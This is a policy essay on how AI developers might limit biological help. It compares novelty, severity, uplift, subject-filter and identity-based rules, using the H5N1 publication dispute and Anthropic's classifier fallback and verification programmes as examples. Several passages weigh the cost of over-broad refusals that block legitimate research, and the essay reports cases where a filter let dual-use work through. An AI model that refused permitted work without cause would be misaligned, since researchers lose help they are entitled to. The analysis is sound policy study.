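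The board therefore wanted to publish the papers' most novel finding, that the virus could adapt in this way, because health officials needed to know it. Much of what it wanted to withhold was less novel. It later described the techniques in both studies as "well-known", though the details also included new data. A strict rule against releasing new knowledge would have suppressed the warning to health officials first.

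In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the dispute. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. On 29 and 30 March the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

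NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides of the divided vote:

- **The majority** thought the data were "not immediately enabling", because the altered viruses seemed less dangerous than the board had first believed. The findings could also help countries watch for dangerous strains, and withholding them could damage the international cooperation on which preparation for a pandemic depends.
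- **The minority** thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". Its members doubted that surveillance would benefit soon, since systems at the time could not detect such a virus quickly enough, and natural strains might evolve differently.

The two groups disagreed about the facts, but both asked how soon someone could misuse the paper and who would benefit from it in the meantime. Neither needed to dispute whether the result was new. If four of the twelve who favored publication had answered those two questions differently, the board would have recommended against it.

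The board also moved towards openness for a practical reason. Redaction made sense only if health officials and flu researchers could still get the missing details, and nobody had found a secure way to give them access. Ken Berns, a board member, told *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism and no agency would take on the job. The remaining options were to publish the details in full or withhold them from almost everyone.

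Francis Collins, then NIH director, announced in April that he and the US health secretary accepted the recommendation (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

That November the board described four attributes that might justify restricting how scientists communicate an H5N1 study. In NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), they are roughly these:

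1. The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm to people or animals.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Countermeasures are missing, inadequate or vulnerable.
4. Misusing the work would take little further information and only readily available skills and materials.

Novelty is not on the list. The board's points to consider before publication include a question about novel information, but a "yes" is only one consideration in the analysis. The board also admitted that the whole exercise depended on "informed but subjective judgments", and it thought one attribute might sometimes outweigh the others.

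### How Gryphon treated published information

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on flu and coronaviruses. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* describes the $1.1 million contract that NIH then gave to Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon mostly studied accidents, theft and the value of the research, but it also examined whether someone could misuse the information.

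*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) counts information risk as remaining only if a finding could be misused and nobody has yet published a way to achieve it. Once the methods are in print, the risk is "already realized (none remains)". On this basis, Gryphon found minimal remaining risk for influenza, where scientists had published methods, and significant remaining risk for the other group of viruses, where they had published less.

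This is the public-availability argument in an official risk assessment. It suited a funder deciding whether to pay for another study, because an eleventh paper may add very little if ten already explain a method. Besides whether a method was public, Gryphon considered how simple it was and which actors could use it, and noted where the published methods fell short.

The rule would work badly for a language model, which can help more people understand the ten papers without adding an eleventh. It also ends caution once a paper has been published. In 2012 six members of the board thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous to communicate, but by 2016 its presence in the literature counted as evidence that little risk was left. The danger of someone using the paper remained, though decisions about future publication could no longer affect it.

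Gryphon's separate work on accidents suggests that new viruses are not necessarily more dangerous than known ones. It compared altered viruses with the natural strains they came from, using the 1918 virus as a benchmark. All but one of the combinations of altered traits it considered would produce a virus that posed less total global risk than the 1918 strain. That strain was already known, and the board had approved publication of its reconstruction with little public argument.

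### What seems to have decided the cases

Defenders of a paper often said that it contained nothing new, and they could usually cite earlier publications. Critics were usually concerned instead that the paper proved something could be done or brought back something that had been lost. The dispute over Wein and Liu's milk-supply paper followed the same pattern.

Universal agreement that a result was new did not prevent its publication. Novelty even helped the case for publishing the mousepox and H5N1 papers, because a warning is more useful to people who have not already heard it. The influential arguments were about how soon someone could use the information, how many people could do so, what defenders would gain, and whether a restriction would work in practice.

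One rule that followed the H5N1 dispute did depend on novelty. From 2013 the US health department would fund certain bird flu experiments only if the resulting virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the department's criteria. The rule excluded viruses with no natural counterpart, even if they were no deadlier than natural ones, largely because studying them brings so little benefit. If a disease would probably never occur outside the laboratory, learning to fight it mainly protects people from the risks of the research itself.

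These cases can't show what would have stopped a paper, because journals published all the papers involved. They are also unrepresentative, because a scientist who quietly abandons a dangerous project, or leaves the worst details out of a manuscript, does not cause a public dispute. Novelty may have influenced some of those private decisions without outsiders knowing.

### Deciding after the work was done

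The H5N1 viruses already existed when the board first saw the papers, so it could recommend changes to a manuscript, but it was too late to choose a safer experiment. In March 2012 the board said that people should identify dual-use concerns early in a project, not when a paper is ready for publication. The horsepox dispute had the same problem. In the editorial *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, Imperiale (2018) asks whether scientists should have reconstructed the virus at all, but they had already done so and published the work by the time the editorial appeared.

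Early review has its own weakness because reviewers have to guess. Two committees reviewed the mousepox proposal before the work began. The researchers told them that the altered virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice, but that this was unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant. Neither committee raised concerns beyond routine containment. Physiology News quotes Alistair Ramsay, who worked on the study, as saying that peer review already weeds out most potentially dangerous proposals for publicly funded research. Review did not stop his own project.

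An AI developer setting a capability threshold faces the same problem as those two committees, with less information. The NSABB had two finished manuscripts, could question the authors, and received a classified briefing. It still reversed its advice within about four months and then split two to one. If a threshold depends on recognising a new hazard, the developer has to make a judgement that was difficult even for a board that could read the results.

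Acting early gives a developer choices that the board lacked. In 2012 the board saw only two ways to distribute sensitive findings, complete openness or something close to classification, and it wanted a third that would reach people with a legitimate need. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can offer that third way, as Anthropic does with Mythos. It can also revise its decision about access later. The board was able to move from redaction to full publication because the journals had waited, but it could not have redacted the papers once they were published. For the same reason, it is safer for a developer to start with a strict threshold and relax it later than to do the reverse.

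## Other places to draw the line

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost every biology question, then loosened the filter two months later. The filter sorted questions by subject, so the company didn't have to decide at either stage whether a question concerned something new. A developer could also draw the line by how much harm might result, how much the model helps a particular kind of person, or who is asking and why.

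### How bad the outcome could be

Severity is the most direct alternative, because the prospect of mass deaths is the reason for having a line. A rule against helping with anything that could kill a million people would cover both a reconstructed old virus and an invented one. US research policy is also based on outcomes now. Anthropic already uses severity to set priorities. In its February risk report, it put biological agents with pandemic potential ahead of chemical weapons. It reasoned that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do as much damage, which would give the authorities a chance to notice the early ones.

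Drawing the line by severity means someone has to choose a threshold of harm, and the thresholds in existing rules differ widely. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In February Anthropic set its upper threshold at damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and in May revised this to damage at least comparable to COVID-19's. By the lowest estimate the company cites, that pandemic killed 7 million people, 140,000 times California's figure. A rule set at the higher figure would not cover a poison that killed a thousand people.

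The severity of a subject is also a poor guide to whether a particular answer about it is dangerous. Plague is one of the deadliest diseases on record, but refusing to summarise its history would protect nobody.

### How much the model helps, and whom

A rule based on uplift would allow the plague summary, since anyone can find one. Of the alternatives, uplift comes closest to measuring what a refusal would achieve. It also applies the same measure to an obscure published fact, a combined finding and months of coaching, so nobody has to decide which of them counts as new.

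But how much uplift a model provides depends on who is using it. A developer can specify that person when it tests a model before release, but it usually doesn't know who the user is during a conversation, so uplift works better for setting capability thresholds than for filtering answers. The rule also needs some measure of severity, because a model that teaches a student to grow harmless cells provides plenty of uplift, and most people would consider that good teaching.

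The main weakness is measurement. Anthropic says it cannot easily translate test results into real-world danger for three reasons: it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and evaluators have to use stand-in tasks instead of the dangerous ones. The Active Site trial could not rule out a small negative effect or a doubling. Estimates this uncertain leave a company a lot of room to reach the verdict it prefers.

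### What the question is about

A question's subject is far easier to judge. Anthropic trains small automated systems, called classifiers, to recognise certain topics. When a classifier detects a barred topic, Fable 5 passes the question to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The classifier does not have to estimate harm or the user's skill, or search the literature for precedents, so it can work in real time on a huge number of conversations.

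The filter wrongly catches many harmless questions. Anthropic deliberately includes a "safety margin" of questions that are very likely harmless, because a filter aimed only at the dangerous ones would miss some. At launch the margin covered nearly all of biology. The company says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter, which would have penalised programmers and accountants as well as biologists. The launch still drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

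For the update of 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which content is in scope, consulted a range of experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions triggered the fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 5 about 85 per cent less often. Patients asking about laboratory results, students and doctors gained the most. Researchers gained much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback. Within those fields, the classifier treats someone checking a ten-year-old result the same as someone proposing an experiment that nobody has tried.

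The 85 per cent figure measures convenience. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish how many get through. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate filter and how much from a more lenient one.

A subject filter can block useful research, such as molecular design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes such work as representative of parts of early drug development. In laboratory tests reported in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. At a typical rate of 12.5 per cent, a laboratory has to test about eight designs to find one that works, while at 50 per cent it has to test two. A biologist with only the public version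 of the model could not use it for this work.

How much that biologist loses depends on the fallback model. On a later protein-design test listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards off. If two models are that close, passing a question from one to the other takes little away from an honest researcher. It also takes little away from an attacker, unless the second model's own filters block the question. Both effects depend on the gap in ability between the models, so a developer can't narrow it to help researchers without also weakening the protection against attackers.

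*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a blog post from June, rejects the whole approach. It argues that an imagined catastrophe justifies nothing without data and careful study, and that Chinese models would limit the effect of such rules to a delay of less than a year. The demand for data is reasonable for laboratory coaching, where trials are possible, but less reasonable for new weapons, since nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment. Even a short delay could be worth having if governments used it to prepare, though it is far from certain that they would.

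Some scientists want to apply subject rules before a model exists. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) mentions an international group of more than 100 scientists who have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training.

### Who is asking, and why

A request that would be alarming from an anonymous account may be routine from a vaccine laboratory. A developer that knows who its users are can answer the two differently, which neither a subject filter nor a novelty rule can do.

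Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos instead of Fable, with safeguards meant for research and development. The other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic set up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. In September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the programme, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

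OpenAI has two equivalent programmes. The first, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, show a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, and use the access only for activities OpenAI has approved. The institution must name someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The second covers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-science model, which OpenAI opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Through a related biodefence scheme, OpenAI pays the access costs of selected developers working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports. This favours defenders,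 as Lewis and colleagues wanted any disclosure of hazardous information to do. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, extend the idea of controlled access to specialised biological software.

These programmes suit large, well-run institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but limits the scheme to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. A retired virologist, a small start-up or a university in a poor country may have a good reason to ask but no compliance office to vouch for them.

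Verification can also fail. An attacker might pass the checks or steal the login of somebody who did. Anthropic called this "unlikely, though not implausible" in February, when one life-sciences company alone could exempt up to 10,000 users from the filters. Suppose each exempt user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of it:

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 cases a year

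With a million such users, the same rate would give ten cases a year. The rate is invented, but Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions, and a check that is good enough for a few thousand people may not be enough for a whole profession. Since November 2025, Anthropic has approved individuals within large organisations instead of exempting everyone who works there, which should help.

### The September 2026 cases

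A developer cannot always determine a user's purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, though not a Fable or Mythos model, for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic had grounds for suspicion, including some of the institutions involved and signs of concealment, but the same work could have contributed to vaccines or medicines, and the company could not establish whether it was legitimate. "We do not assert that they intended harm," Anthropic wrote of the scientists, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

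An Associated Press story carried by WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (2026), began by attributing all the misuse in Anthropic's report, from cyberattacks to biology, to "bad actors". Anthropic did not claim this about the biology cases.

In two of the five cases, the filter let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was "by design". It had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were researchers studying new compounds that could become either medicines or toxic agents. Anthropic later closed the accounts, but in both cases it says it did so because the users were in countries where it does not offer its service.

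These two cases are the best practical evidence that developers' safeguards should cover more than known hazards. Drug companies routinely look for new compounds, though, so the cases don't justify a filter that blocks everything new.

Asking the scientists about their purpose might not have helped either, even if they had answered honestly. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

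Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. That seems right, but the people in these cases were working scientists, some backed by credible institutions. A check of identity and affiliation might only have confirmed what they said. The developer would still have had to decide which institutions and governments to trust. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies now have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

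The evidence is limited because it comes from one company and outsiders cannot check it against the withheld details. Anthropic does not take it as a sign that an attack is near. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What it would cost to cover new hazards

A filter for known weapons can look for the agents and steps that specialists know matter. Nobody has a list of these for a new hazard. The early work involves reading papers, choosing a biological target and predicting how molecules will behave, just as it does for a team developing a painkiller. The two projects may look different only near the end, so a filter that caught the early stages would have to cover much of drug discovery.

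In February Anthropic warned that extending its strongest filters that far could have "serious costs to society". The company was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm.

A rough version of that test compares the harm a refusal prevents with the harm it does. For a given kind of request, refusing is worthwhile if:

q × u × H > (1 − q) × c

Here q is the share of requests that come from people who would misuse the answer, u is how much the answer raises their chance of success, H is the harm if they succeed, and c is the average harm from refusing everyone else. Suppose one request in a million comes from an attacker, the answer raises that person's chance by 1 in 1,000, and success would kill a million people. Refusing a million such requests would then prevent 1,000 expected deaths:

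1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

If those refusals also delayed medicines that would have saved 2,000 people, the filter would do more harm than good. If the developer verified its users and the share of attackers fell to one in 100 million, refusing a million requests from this group would prevent only ten expected deaths, and the case for answering would be much stronger. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of q to within a factor of a hundred.

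The example shows why Anthropic could block so much in June after doubting in February that it should. Offering a restricted public version of a model and a less restricted one for verified users lets most legitimate research avoid the filter. But the filter came first, and the access programme followed slowly. On 27 August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced free credits and discounts, and said that biologists and chemists would have to use its Opus models for now. For several months, most of them faced the obstacles to legitimate research that had worried Anthropic in February.

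### Where novelty fits

Novelty can inform each of these judgements but can't replace any of them. In the test above, u and c tend to be higher when the answer is unpublished, because neither an attacker nor an honest researcher could easily get it elsewhere. Novelty is weak evidence about q, because honest researchers also want new results.

Novelty is most useful as a reason to examine a request more closely. A classifier learns from examples, so it is least reliable on requests unlike any in its training. A developer could send such requests from verified users to a human specialist, who would judge the possible harm and the purpose of the work. The specialist would need to show only that the existing rules did not cover the idea, not that it had no precedent. This review would be too slow for anonymous users who expect a reply in seconds, and for them a subject filter is probably the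 best a developer can do.

### The four test cases under each rule

The table assumes that all four cases concern a virus that could kill millions, and that the developer's filter covers virology.

| Test case | Novelty | Severity | Uplift | Subject area | Identity and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Repeating a published fact | Allow | Restrict | Allow if most people would find and understand it anyway | Restrict | Allow for verified users |
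| (b) Joining scattered findings | Unclear | Restrict | Restrict if the user would not have reached the conclusion | Restrict | Allow if it fits the user's approved work |
| (c) Coaching a novice | Allow | Restrict | Restrict if coaching works | Restrict | Restrict, unless an institution supervises the novice |
| (d) Designing something without precedent | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict if the team would otherwise lack the expertise | Restrict | Allow for a verified team with an approved project |

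Severity and subject area give the same answer in every row, so neither can separate a textbook fact from a new design once the topic is dangerous enough. The two would disagree if the virus were harmless to people, because a severity rule would allow all four cases and a virology filter would still block them. If the danger came from a field the filter did not cover, the severity rule would block the cases and the filter would allow them.

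Novelty and identity rules differ most sharply. A novelty rule lets the model help novices but not experts, while an identity rule does the opposite. The fear behind an identity rule is plausible because novices are numerous and unvetted. The fear behind a novelty rule is also plausible, because a team with real credentials is the one that could build something unprecedented, and the September cases show how little credentials can reveal about purpose.

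Uplift is the only column in which every answer depends on evidence about people, so its answers could match either rule. They match identity if coaching works and the experts would have managed without the model, or novelty if coaching fails and the model supplies expertise the team could not hire.

In practice Anthropic combines several columns. Uplift determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, subject determines what the public version will discuss, and identity determines who may go further. The novice in (c) gets whatever help the Opus models and their own filters allow. The team in (d) gets more if Anthropic trusts it, though some filters still apply to verified users.
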